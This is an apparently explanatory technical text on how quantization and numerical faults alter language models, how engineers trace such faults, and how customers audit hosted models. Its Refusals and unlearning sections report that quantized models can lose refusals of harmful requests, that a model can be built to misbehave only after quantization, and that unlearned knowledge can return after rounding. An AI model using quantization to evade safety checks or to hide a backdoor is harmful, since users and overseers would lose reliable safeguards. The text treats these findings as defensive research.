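Two versions of a model can get the same score but answer different questions correctly. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared 16-bit models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with compressed versions on multiple-choice and other short tests. Accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point, but up to 13.6% of answers *flipped*, meaning they changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

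Flips from right to wrong and flips from wrong to right offset each other in average accuracy. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) expresses the flip rate as the sum of the two rates and the change in accuracy as their difference.

Rounding turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these changes largely cancel in the score. This is surprising because, on a four-option question, a right answer can go wrong in three ways, while a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explained it by the margin, here the gap in probability between the two best options. Models tend to have narrow margins on the questions they get wrong, so rounding changes those answers more often. On MMLU, 4-bit rounding changed 5.0% of the 70B Llama 2 model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right, about 33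 right answers become wrong and 46 wrong answers change. If half of those 46 become right, the score falls by only one point, although 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Perplexity has the same weakness. It depends on the average log-probability of the correct tokens, so random errors that raise some log-probabilities and lower others by the same total amount leave it unchanged.

Later studies found the same pattern in newer models and formats. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1 to 8 billion weights at 2 to 16 bits. Compressing one 7-billion-weight model to 4 bits lowered its score on a test of physical common sense from 68.9% to 68.7%, a net loss of about four questions out of 1,838, but about 89 answers flipped. They also found that 56% of the probability for the next token after the prompt had moved to other tokens.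 They acknowledge that this shift does not show that answers became worse, since much of it may be between different ways of starting the same answer.

Two methods with similar accuracy can also have very different flip rates. *HiFA4* (2026) ran the attention of Qwen3-8B in a 4-bit format on Huawei's Ascend chips. The plain conversion changed 16.3% of MMLU answers and turned 1,071 right answers wrong. An improved method changed 8.2% and turned 465 right answers wrong. Their average accuracy over four tests differed by less than half a point, at 1.12 and 0.70 points below BF16.

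Flip counts are hard to interpret, however, when the full-precision model scores near chance. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports that Vicuna-7B scored 52% on WinoGrande at both full and 6-bit precision, although the two versions barely agreed on which questions they got right. WinoGrande offers two options per question, so 52% is close to chance, and two models guessing at random would disagree on about half the questions even without rounding.

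Whether flips matter depends on the use. For someone who only cares about average quality, a right answer gained makes up for one lost. For a company that has already tested its product on the original model, each flip is an unapproved change in behaviour. Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips scored significantly worse on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations and GPT-4 did the grading, but the result suggests that flips on short tests can be a sign of damage in longer text.

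### Long inputs and other languages

Most standard tests use short questions. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested quantized versions of five Llama and Qwen models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and on texts the models wrote themselves. Average scores across all tasks fell by 0.2 and 0.8 points with the two 8-bit methods. With the 4-bit methods, they fell by 1.8 points for AWQ, 2.7 for GPTQ and 6.9 for the format of bitsandbytes, a library that quantizes without calibration text. According to Mekala and colleagues, this format is the default 4-bit choice in common software.

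When models had to find planted facts, they lost more points on longer inputs. At 128,000 tokens, 4-bit models lost up to 23 points on average. Kurtić and colleagues had also tested planted facts, but their 4-bit 70B model lost only 1.1 points. They used a well-tuned GPTQ recipe and averaged the score over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. If a model loses six points at the longest of six lengths and none at the others, its average falls by one point.

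Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding error in rotary position embeddings, which grows with length, may be responsible. That does not fit the 4-bit results very well, because the 4-bit methods compress the weights and leave the position arithmetic unchanged from the BF16 version.

The loss also depended on the language of the text. Models with 4-bit weights lost 2.1 to 4.6 points at finding facts in long English texts. With the bitsandbytes format, they lost 14 points in other widely written languages and 8.4 in languages with few texts online, such as Swahili and Tamil. An English-only test would have missed most of this damage. At 8 bits, no group lost more than 1.3 points. Results for single languages are rough because each combination of language, length and task had only 50 examples.

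An average can also hide a change in what the model does. When asked to write biographies, the 70B Llama model made no checkable claims in 29% of its answers in BF16, 30% in FP8 and 52% in the bitsandbytes format. The error rate among the claims it did make would not show this change.

### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but ordinary benchmarks contain no such requests. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks, including a new set of 1,067 hand-picked questions. Quantization often made the models less safe, and no method was consistently the safest. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the AWQ method was safer at 4 bits than the QUIP# method. On a Mistral model, AWQ was the safest of the three methods tested, while QUIK, which had done best on Llama,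 was the least safe.

The same study included a Llama model modified to stop it refusing requests. Questions that required a written answer clearly distinguished it from the original, but a multiple-choice safety test did not. This may be because choosing the safest option requires knowing what is safe, and a model can know this without acting on it.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether good text quality could justify skipping safety tests. He compared 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion weights. He measured quality with BERTScore, which scores how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference text. In nine combinations, quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The table shows some of these nine.

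| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The number of bits does not explain this pattern. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ files, all of them 4-bit, were in this group, but the 4-bit GGUF files changed refusals by at most 2.7 points when a second model judged the answers. Kadadekar found that weights in neurons linked to refusals had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this did not distinguish the dangerous files from the harmless ones. Only direct tests of refusals did so reliably.

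Studies agree less on which methods are safer. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that every method it tried weakened safety and that methods applied after training did the most harm, whereas *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* found that two forms of quantization-aware training were less safe. *Exact on Paper* cites evidence that rounding the KV cache to FP8 can remove refusals while barely changing perplexity. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Kadadekar cites, showed that someone can build a model that misbehaves only after quantization.

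### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

*Unlearning* is extra training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private data or a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six such methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that also protect the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. For one method, the figure for the novels rose from 13% to about 89%.

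Unlearning has to make small changes to the weights, because large ones ruin the model. People therefore use learning rates of about 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for training Llama 3 8B.

The largest weight in a group sets the rounding step, so if that weight is 0.4, the 4-bit step is about 0.05. An edit of 0.001 changes a weight's rounded value only if it pushes the weight across the boundary between two levels, which happens to about one weight in 50. The others round to the same values as before unlearning, so the 4-bit model is almost the same as a 4-bit copy of the original. In 8 bits, the step is about 0.003 and the same edit would change the rounded values of about a third of the weights, so more of the unlearning should survive.

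*QUAIL* (2026) formally states that unlearning fails if most weights change by less than half a rounding step. This condition seems too broad, because edits of 0.4 steps would change the rounded values of about 40% of the weights, and a model with that many changed weights need not behave like the original. The danger is clear only for edits much smaller than a step.

Zhang and colleagues tried larger learning rates, limited to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This helped, but the result depended heavily on the settings. Later methods aim for edits that survive rounding:

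- Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, use LoRA, so that all the changes go into the add-on weights and each one is larger.
- *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, although the 4-bit models became somewhat less useful.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) got mixed results at 4 bits. Its score for remembered knowledge fell from 30.9 to 25.5 on the novels and rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on the news articles, where lower is better.

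Because rounding causes the problem, testing only the full-precision model gives a developer little reason to believe that a 4-bit version has forgotten anything.

The same explanation doesn't seem to account for lost refusals, even though developers usually add refusals late in training. If it did, all 4-bit formats should lose them, but Kadadekar's 4-bit GGUF files mostly kept theirs.

### Bit width, model size and task

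At 8 bits, the optimistic and pessimistic studies mostly agree. Kurtić and colleagues and Mekala and colleagues both found average losses too small to distinguish from noise, at least with good recipes. But there were exceptions on single tasks: the 70B Llama model lost 11.1 points when checking claims about whole novels, and the share of short-story constraints that FP8 models satisfied fell by 1.8 points.

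The choice of method matters most at 4 bits. A tuned GPTQ or AWQ file of a large model does about as well as the original on short English questions, which is what most published comparisons measure. Kurtić and colleagues say they did not examine multilingual tasks or compression of the KV cache, so their results do not conflict with the losses found in those areas. The losses at 2 and 3 bits are hard to dispute, since small uncalibrated files may fail completely and even a good 2-bit file of a 27-billion-weight model does worse on long tasks.

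Rounding usually harms larger models less. Dutta and colleagues found fewer flips in larger models, and in Mekala and colleagues' test of story writing, 7-billion-weight Qwen models lost 6.8 points of coherence, 32-billion-weight ones lost 2, and 72-billion-weight ones gained 0.7. But large models can still do much worse after rounding. On finding facts in long multilingual texts, the 70B Llama model lost 59 points with the bitsandbytes format, while the 72B Qwen model gained 0.6.

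People with limited memory usually have to choose between a large model quantized to a few bits per weight and a small one kept at 16. Lee, Park and colleagues compared models with 1 to 405 billion weights on 13 datasets and found that the larger quantized model generally did better. But quantized models often had trouble following instructions, so anyone who needs exact formats or has long lists of requirements should test for that before choosing the larger model.

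## Finding and tracing a numerical failure

A benchmark needs thousands of questions to detect a small drop in accuracy because it records only whether each answer was right. The model's output probabilities hold far more information, since at every token the model assigns one to each of 100,000 or more possible next tokens. Comparing these probabilities with those from a run at higher numerical precision can expose a fault after a few prompts, and comparing the activations shows where in the model the fault begins.

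### Comparison with a trusted reference

An engineer runs the suspect setup and a trusted one, the *reference*, on the same input and compares the results. For a model served in BF16, a good reference runs the same weights in FP32, one request at a time, with caching and compilation turned off. For a low-bit model file, the reference is the 16-bit original. For a suspect chip, it is the same program on another chip.

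No reference is perfectly correct, so *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing hosted models, defines an ideal deterministic run in full precision and measures how closely a real run approximates it.

Both setups have to process the same tokens. If each generated its own answer, the texts could diverge, and the comparison would mix the effects of the fault with those of the different wording. The usual solution is to generate an answer with the reference setup, feed that text to both setups, and compare the probabilities they give for each next token.

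In a comparison, the suspect setup should process text the same way it does in service. LMSYS Org's *SGLang v0.5.12.post1 is live* (2026) announces a fix for garbled text that DeepSeek V4-Pro produced on NVIDIA's B200 and B300 chips when SGLang processed one token at a time. A comparison that fed in the whole answer at once would probably have missed the error.

Three measures are useful. The *relative error* of a layer is

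relative error = ‖x − r‖ / ‖r‖

where r is the layer's output in the reference, x is its output in the suspect setup, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If r = (3, 4) and x = (3.03, 3.96), the difference has length 0.05 and r has length 5, so the relative error is 1%.

*Top-token agreement* is the share of positions at which both setups give the highest probability to the same token. The *KL divergence* compares the whole distributions. If p is a token's probability in the reference and q its probability in the suspect setup, then

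KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

which is zero when the distributions are identical. The table shows two positions in a text, with a vocabulary of only three tokens.

| Position | Reference | Suspect setup | Same top token? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near tie | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.05 | no | 0.003 |
| confident prediction | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | yes | 0.146 |

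Comparing only the top tokens would flag the harmless difference at the near tie, where the top token changes although the two distributions are almost the same. It would miss the serious error at the confident prediction, because the suspect setup gives the main alternative five times the probability it should have without changing the top token.

To locate a fault, the engineer computes the relative error after every layer. In a healthy BF16 model, this error usually rises gradually, because each layer adds its own rounding error to what it receives. If the errors after five successive layers are 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 31% and 33%, the fourth layer needs a closer look. The engineer then runs that layer on the reference's input. If its output is still about 30% off, the fault is in that layer. If the error disappears, the layer was only amplifying a small error from earlier layers.

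Rounding can also hide a programming error. *TTrace* (2025), a system for finding silent bugs in distributed training, compares a training program with a reference version. In one example, a buggy program had nearly the same loss and gradient norm as the reference for many steps. Short formats make such bugs harder to find because their rounding errors are large. A bug that changes an output by 0.3% is hard to see in BF16, where rounding can change a single number by 0.4%.

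Running both programs in FP32 shrinks the rounding error but leaves the 0.3% from the bug. A gap that stays the same size at higher precision therefore suggests a bug in the code rather than rounding. On NVIDIA GPUs, the engineer must first turn off the setting that cuts the inputs of FP32 multiplications to 10 mantissa bits.

### Setting a tolerance from healthy runs

A change in the generated text is a poor sign of a numerical failure. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only the attention kernel within one serving program altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. The probabilities also vary, but an engineer can measure in advance by how much. *IMMACULATE* relies on the same idea, that purely numerical errors have a stable distribution, so a different model or aggressive quantization stands out.

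*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers language models choose, gives an idea of how much results normally differ between setups. It compared models in BF16 on NVIDIA's CUDA software with the same models in FP16 on Apple's Metal. The most common choice was the same in 3,575 of 3,715 conditions, or 96.2%. The median *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, was 0.017, and a tenth of the conditions exceeded 0.071. The distance of 0.04 for the near tie in the table above is therefore ordinary, but the distance of 0.20 for the confident prediction is unusually large.

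These figures exclude conditions in which either machine produced invalid output, and the study did not diagnose the cause. The exclusion is reasonable when estimating healthy variation, but it makes the two setups look more interchangeable than they were.

The comparison should use probabilities at temperature 1. At a temperature near zero, almost all the probability falls on one token, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference moves the distance from 0 to almost 1. In the same study, greedy choices agreed in 117 of 125 conditions, and the largest distance in the other eight was the maximum possible.

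An engineer can set a tolerance as follows.

1. Choose about 100 prompts, including long ones and several languages, and let the reference answer them.
2. Run the answers through several setups known to be healthy, with different batch sizes and chips and with the cache on and off. Record the KL divergence from the reference for each prompt.
3. Set the tolerance at the value that only 1% of these results exceed.
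4. Run the new setup on the same prompts and count how many exceed the tolerance.

Stopping the release whenever one of 100 prompts exceeds the tolerance would be too strict, because a healthy setup would fail that rule 63% of the time if the prompts are independent. Requiring at least five such prompts cuts the false alarm rate to about 0.3%. A fault that pushed a tenth of all prompts over the tolerance would still trigger the alarm 98% of the time, but one that affected a single prompt in a thousand would almost always go undetected.

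The tolerance applies only to the number format and types of chip used to set it. A tolerance set from BF16 runs is far too loose for FP32, and one set on a single type of GPU may raise false alarms on another.

### From symptom to cause

Once a comparison has confirmed a fault, the engineer changes one thing at a time. *The Integer Alibi* (2026), which traces differences between kernels in 8-bit models, orders earlier studies by what each varied while holding everything else fixed, from the whole platform down to a single kernel. The same order works for diagnosis, because a coarse change, such as switching to another serving program, rules out many causes at once.

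| Symptom | Candidate causes | Experiment | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| one token repeated from the start, such as "!" or padding | NaN from overflow or underflow; damaged weights | change the precision to BF16 or FP32 | normal text points to range |
| different answers to one prompt at temperature 0 | batch size; prefix cache | send requests one at a time, with the cache off | identical answers point to the order of addition |
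| garbled text on some machines only | defective chip; faulty kernel for one chip type | run the same request on another chip of the same type, then on another type | failure on one device points to hardware, failure on the whole type to its kernel |
| fluent text but scores well below the published ones | chat template; sampling settings; kernels | send identical tokens and settings to another runtime | a gap that closes points to the template or settings |
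| missing or malformed tool calls | chat template; coarse weights | replace the template, then run the 16-bit weights | whichever change helps identifies the cause |
| nonsense from a low-bit file | corrupt file; unsuitable recipe | rebuild it with the same recipe, then with calibration | an identical rebuild points to the recipe |
| loops in long answers only | coarse weights; rounded KV cache; low temperature | restore the 16-bit cache, then the 16-bit weights | loops that remain in 16 bits come from the model or the sampling |
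| garbled text only under heavy load | cache errors; a kernel that depends on batch size | replay the request alone, then under load | failure under load alone points to the serving system |
| wrong output only after compilation | compiler bug; fewer digits in a merged operation | turn the compiler off | correct output points to the compiler |
| sudden jump in the training loss | defective chip; overflow; bad data | repeat the step on other machines from the saved model | a jump that repeats everywhere points to software or data |

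A change that removes the symptom may not identify the cause, because it can change other things too. Switching from FP16 to BF16, for example, can also make the software choose a different kernel. Moving to another chip may change the kernel, the batch size and the compiler's choices together. After a coarse change removes the symptom, the engineer should therefore restore the old setup and change only the suspected operation.

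The chat template is worth checking early because the check takes only minutes. A program adds this text around a user's message to mark who is speaking and which tools the model may call. Printing the token IDs that each program feeds to the model shows any difference. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match the tool-calling of Moonshot AI's own service when running its Kimi K2 model on vLLM. Its main advice is to use copies of the model with updated chat templates. Changing the number format would not have had the same effect.

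Faults that depend on the batch are the hardest to reproduce, since the engineer doesn't control which requests arrive together. Deterministic serving helps, as *LLM-42* points out, because if ordinary rounding is repeatable, any remaining difference between two batches is a bug.

### A model that prints only exclamation marks

This example is invented, but its arithmetic matches that of the FP16 faults in the Gemma models. A company serves a model in FP16, and every answer is "!" repeated up to the length limit.

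The engineer sends one short prompt at temperature 0 and prints the logits, which are all NaN, as in the Qwen model that printed the same symbol. A wrong template or a strange sampling setting would give poor text with ordinary logits, so both are unlikely. Every layer after the fault probably contains NaN too, so the engineer looks for the first place where a value stops being finite, recording the largest value at several points. The engineer also repeats the run in BF16.

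| Point in the model | Largest value in FP16 | Largest value in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| output of layer 1 | 212 | 212 |
| output of layer 2 | 330 | 330 |
| product inside layer 3 | infinity | 92,160 |
| after the next normalization | NaN | 9.4 |
| logits | NaN | 21 |

Layer 3 multiplies two lists of activations entry by entry. At one position, the entries are 280 and 330, and their product is 92,400. BF16 stores this as 92,160, but in FP16 it exceeds 65,504, the largest finite value, and becomes infinity. The next normalization divides infinity by infinity, which gives NaN.

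The BF16 run also produces sensible text, which suggests that the failure comes from FP16's limited range. To confirm this, the engineer returns to FP16 and computes only that product and the normalization in FP32, and the text is normal again. A second chip gives infinity at the same point, so the hardware is not the cause.

If the chip supports BF16, the simplest fix is to switch the whole model to it. Otherwise, the engineer can keep the two operations in FP32. In either case, the engineer should compare the repaired model with the FP32 reference, including on a text of several thousand tokens, where different positions would round to the same BF16 value.

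If the first bad value is instead NaN and all the inputs to that operation were finite, the likely cause is zero divided by zero, and the engineer should look for a divisor that underflowed. The values close to zero that vmpuri saw in a quantized Llama model fit this pattern.

### Differences between software stacks

A program for running models depends on other software, including PyTorch, NVIDIA's matrix library and the code that splits text into tokens, and together they form the *software stack*. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (August 2026) pointed out that programs also differ in how they fill in the chat template, set sampling parameters and process the finished text. These differences change scores without any rounding, so a difference in scores between two stacks is not evidence of a numerical failure on its own.

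Published research often gives too little information to reconstruct the stack. Pape and colleagues counted 200 programs for running language models. They also screened about 35,000 machine-learning papers and found 9,018 that involved running such models locally. Of these, only about 36% of the papers without published code named the program used. A third of the published code repositories listed no dependencies.

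Chinese developers face the same problem when they install open models on their own servers. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Inference Stack Bottleneck* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 analysis by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The analysis attributes weak local performance to the software stack and counts 734 packages that can cause trouble. It lists differences in floating-point precision, the order of addition and the instructions a chip supports. It also mentions that the top token can flip and tool calls can become less accurate after small changes to the quantization of the KV cache.

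AsiaAI.FYI gives no figure for the size of any of these effects and does not name the researchers. A difference could come from any of the 734 packages, though most of them probably do not affect the arithmetic.

If one software stack works and another fails, an engineer can search even a long list of packages for the cause. The engineer replaces half of the failing stack's packages with the versions from the working one and repeats the comparison. If a single package is responsible, ten rounds of halving are enough to find it among 734. But packages require particular versions of one another, so an engineer often has to swap them in groups, and two packages may cause the fault only in combination. Starting from a complete copy of the model maker's own software environment avoids most of this work.

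### Automatic checks during training

A training program can check for *invariants*, rules that every healthy run obeys. For example, all machines should hold the same weights after an update, and most weights that received a gradient should have changed. TrainCheck, which Yuxuan Jiang, Ziming Zhou and colleagues presented in 2025, infers invariants automatically and, according to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026), uses them to detect silent errors during training. *torchtest2* (2026) offers simpler sanity checks for PyTorch models that a programmer can run with a single call.

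Checking an invariant can catch an error before the loss changes and needs no second training run, but it catches only errors that break the invariant. If a corrupted gradient enters the average that all machines share, their weights stay identical, so a check that the weights are equal still passes. A 4-bit run that finishes with a loss 2% too high may not break any invariant either, and only a control run in BF16 would reveal the error.

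Rules can also raise false alarms. Many BF16 weights stay the same after a small update even when an FP32 master copy records it correctly, so a rule requiring every BF16 weight to change would raise an alarm at almost every step.

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* also notes that research on silent bugs has focused more on users' code and libraries than on compilers. A rule that checks only the programmer's code may not show which merged or reordered operation introduced an error, so it is still necessary to test with the compiler turned off.

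### Audits of hosted models

Customers of a hosted model usually see only the text it generates. They can't record activations, and the provider may change the number format, the hardware or the model itself without notice.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed this problem as a two-sample statistical test. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The researchers published a million answers from five models, including quantized and watermarked versions, for evaluating such methods.

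Suppose the trusted copy answers "42" to a question in 14 of 20 attempts and the service in 6 of 20. If the two were the same model, the labels "trusted" and "service" would be arbitrary. Randomly shuffling the labels produces a difference at least this large about 2.6% of the time, so at the usual 5% threshold the test rejects the hypothesis that the two are the same model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. It covered eight model configurations and four sets of questions. At one service, the answers labelled GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones on both AIME 2025 and GPQA. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, eight independent tests of honest services would raise at least one false alarm 34% of the time, so rejections on two different tests are much better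 evidence than one rejection.

A rejection does not show why the answers differ. The service might use coarser weights, another prompt template or a different model, and its answers might be better. A pass does not show that the service is free of faults, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A test made of short questions would miss a fault that appears only in long conversations.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

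Model makers have an advantage over customers in finding these failures because they know how their model should behave. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models so that other companies can serve them. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot found a large gap between its own service and a third-party one on a benchmark, then tested more providers and found that such gaps were widespread. It released the Kimi Vendor Verifier in response.

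The verifier first tests whether a provider applies settings such as temperature correctly, and no benchmark runs until the provider passes. Clauday's *Moonshot ships KVV* lists the other five checks, which cover reading text in images, processing pictures, long answers to AIME 2025 problems, tool calls, and SWE-Bench programming tasks. The AIME check is most likely to expose a rounded KV cache or coarsely rounded weights, because these tend to cause errors mainly in long answers.

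The tool-call check started as a separate program. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that it sends a provider the same prompts as the official service and records whether each one calls a tool. The main score, called trigger similarity, is

2 × (prompts where both call a tool) / (official tool calls + provider's tool calls)

A second score is the share of tool calls whose arguments have the required format. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists November 2025 results for the Kimi K2 Thinking model, with a similarity threshold of 73%. Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls and the provider Fireworks made 1,703, all in the correct format. Both therefore had a format score of 100%, even though Fireworks called tools 13% less often.

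The similarity score is more sensitive but still permissive. If Moonshot's service had also called a tool on every prompt where Fireworks did, the similarity would be 93%, well above the threshold. A provider that called tools at random on half of the prompts would score about 50%. The threshold probably has to be loose because the test runs at temperature 1, where even the official service's results would differ between runs on some prompts.

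The verifier detects that a provider differs from Moonshot's service, but it doesn't identify the cause and can't detect a fault that both share. Its prompts are public, so a dishonest provider could recognise them and answer with better settings than its customers get.

### Verification from probabilities and random seeds

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which reveal more than the text does. A customer can regularly send the same tiny request and watch these values for a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did this with GPT-4.1 for two weeks, using the single letter "x" as the prompt. The log-probabilities varied between identical requests, as expected when rounding depends on the batch and the GPU. No single value is correct, so the customer has to compare the spread of values over time.

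This kind of tracking doesn't need a copy of the weights, so it can be used on closed models. It cannot detect a fault that was already there when tracking began, and a shift it does detect might come from new hardware, a new number format or an updated model.

For open models, *DiFR* (2025) offers a stricter test. Its main method, Token-DiFR, relies on random sampling being repeatable when the random seed is known. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the software picks A whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.6. If the seed produces 0.45, a correct server must return A. A server with badly rounded weights might give A a probability of only 0.4 and return B. Because the seed is known, B is evidence that the server computed different probabilities, though it would otherwise be an unremarkable result.

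In this two-token example, healthy rounding that moves the boundary by 0.001 would change about one token in 1,000. Coarse weights that move it by 0.05 would change about 15 tokens in 300. DiFR detected 4-bit quantization from 300 output tokens with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A second method, Activation-DiFR, reached the same AUC with two tokens, but the provider has to send extra data with the text.

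The false alarm rate depends on where the auditor sets the threshold, so an AUC alone does not determine it. If 0.1% of healthy samples exceed the threshold and one sample in 10,000 is faulty, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. An auditor should therefore repeat the check on a fresh sample before accusing a provider.

Token-DiFR needs a trusted copy of the model and a server that uses the agreed seed. It tests only whether the server did the computation it was supposed to do, so it still passes if the reference and the server share a wrong chat template or a faulty kernel. The high figure is for 4-bit weights, and a milder change such as an FP8 cache would presumably take more tokens to detect.

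### Garbled text from GLM-5 under load

A serving system can corrupt a model's text even when the weights and all the arithmetic are correct. *Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving*, published by Zhipu AI (Z.ai) in April 2026, describes such a case. The company's systems handle hundreds of millions of calls a day from coding agents, according to the news summary *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. Users of its GLM-5 models had reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex tasks.

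Replaying the tasks locally produced normal answers, which suggested that the model itself was not the main cause. The engineers then imitated the live service by raising the load and changing the balance between the machines that process prompts and the machines that write answers, which many large services keep separate. Under these conditions, 3 to 5 requests in 10,000 went wrong. At a rate of 4 in 10,000, a test of 100 requests has only a 4% chance of showing the fault, and a 95% chance requires about 7,500 requests.

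Reading answers by hand is impractical at that rate, so the engineers took an automatic signal from *speculative decoding*, where a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses together, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Garbled text came with very few accepted guesses, which indicated that the KV cache did not match the text. Repetition came with unusually many, since a loop is easy to predict. Zhipu now stops an answer if the average accepted length is below 1.4 after 128 tokens, or if the share of accepted guesses exceeds 0.96.

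This monitor adds almost no computation because the server computes both numbers anyway. But the upper limit could also stop a coding agent that is correctly copying a long file, since copied text is as predictable as a loop. The monitor would miss fluent but wrong answers.

The main cause was a memory conflict. When the service cancelled a request, the machine generating the answer could reassign that request's space in the KV cache to a new request while the machine processing the prompt was still writing to it. The new request then read keys and values computed from another request's text. The numbers were accurate, so running the model in FP32 would not have fixed the error.

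With the repair, the answering machine tells the prompt machine about the cancellation and reuses the memory only after the prompt machine confirms that no write has started or that all writes have finished. This lowered the rate of bad answers from over 0.001% of calls to below 0.0003%. The rate in the reproduction was much higher, at 0.03% to 0.05%, presumably because the engineers had increased the load to provoke the fault, though the summary doesn't include a reason for the difference.

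The engineers found a second timing error. To save GPU memory, the service moves parts of the cache elsewhere and loads them back when a request needs them, but the computation sometimes began before the loading had finished. They made the computation wait for the data. Both errors depended on timing, so the engineers could not have found them by comparing one request at a time against a reference, however precise the comparison.
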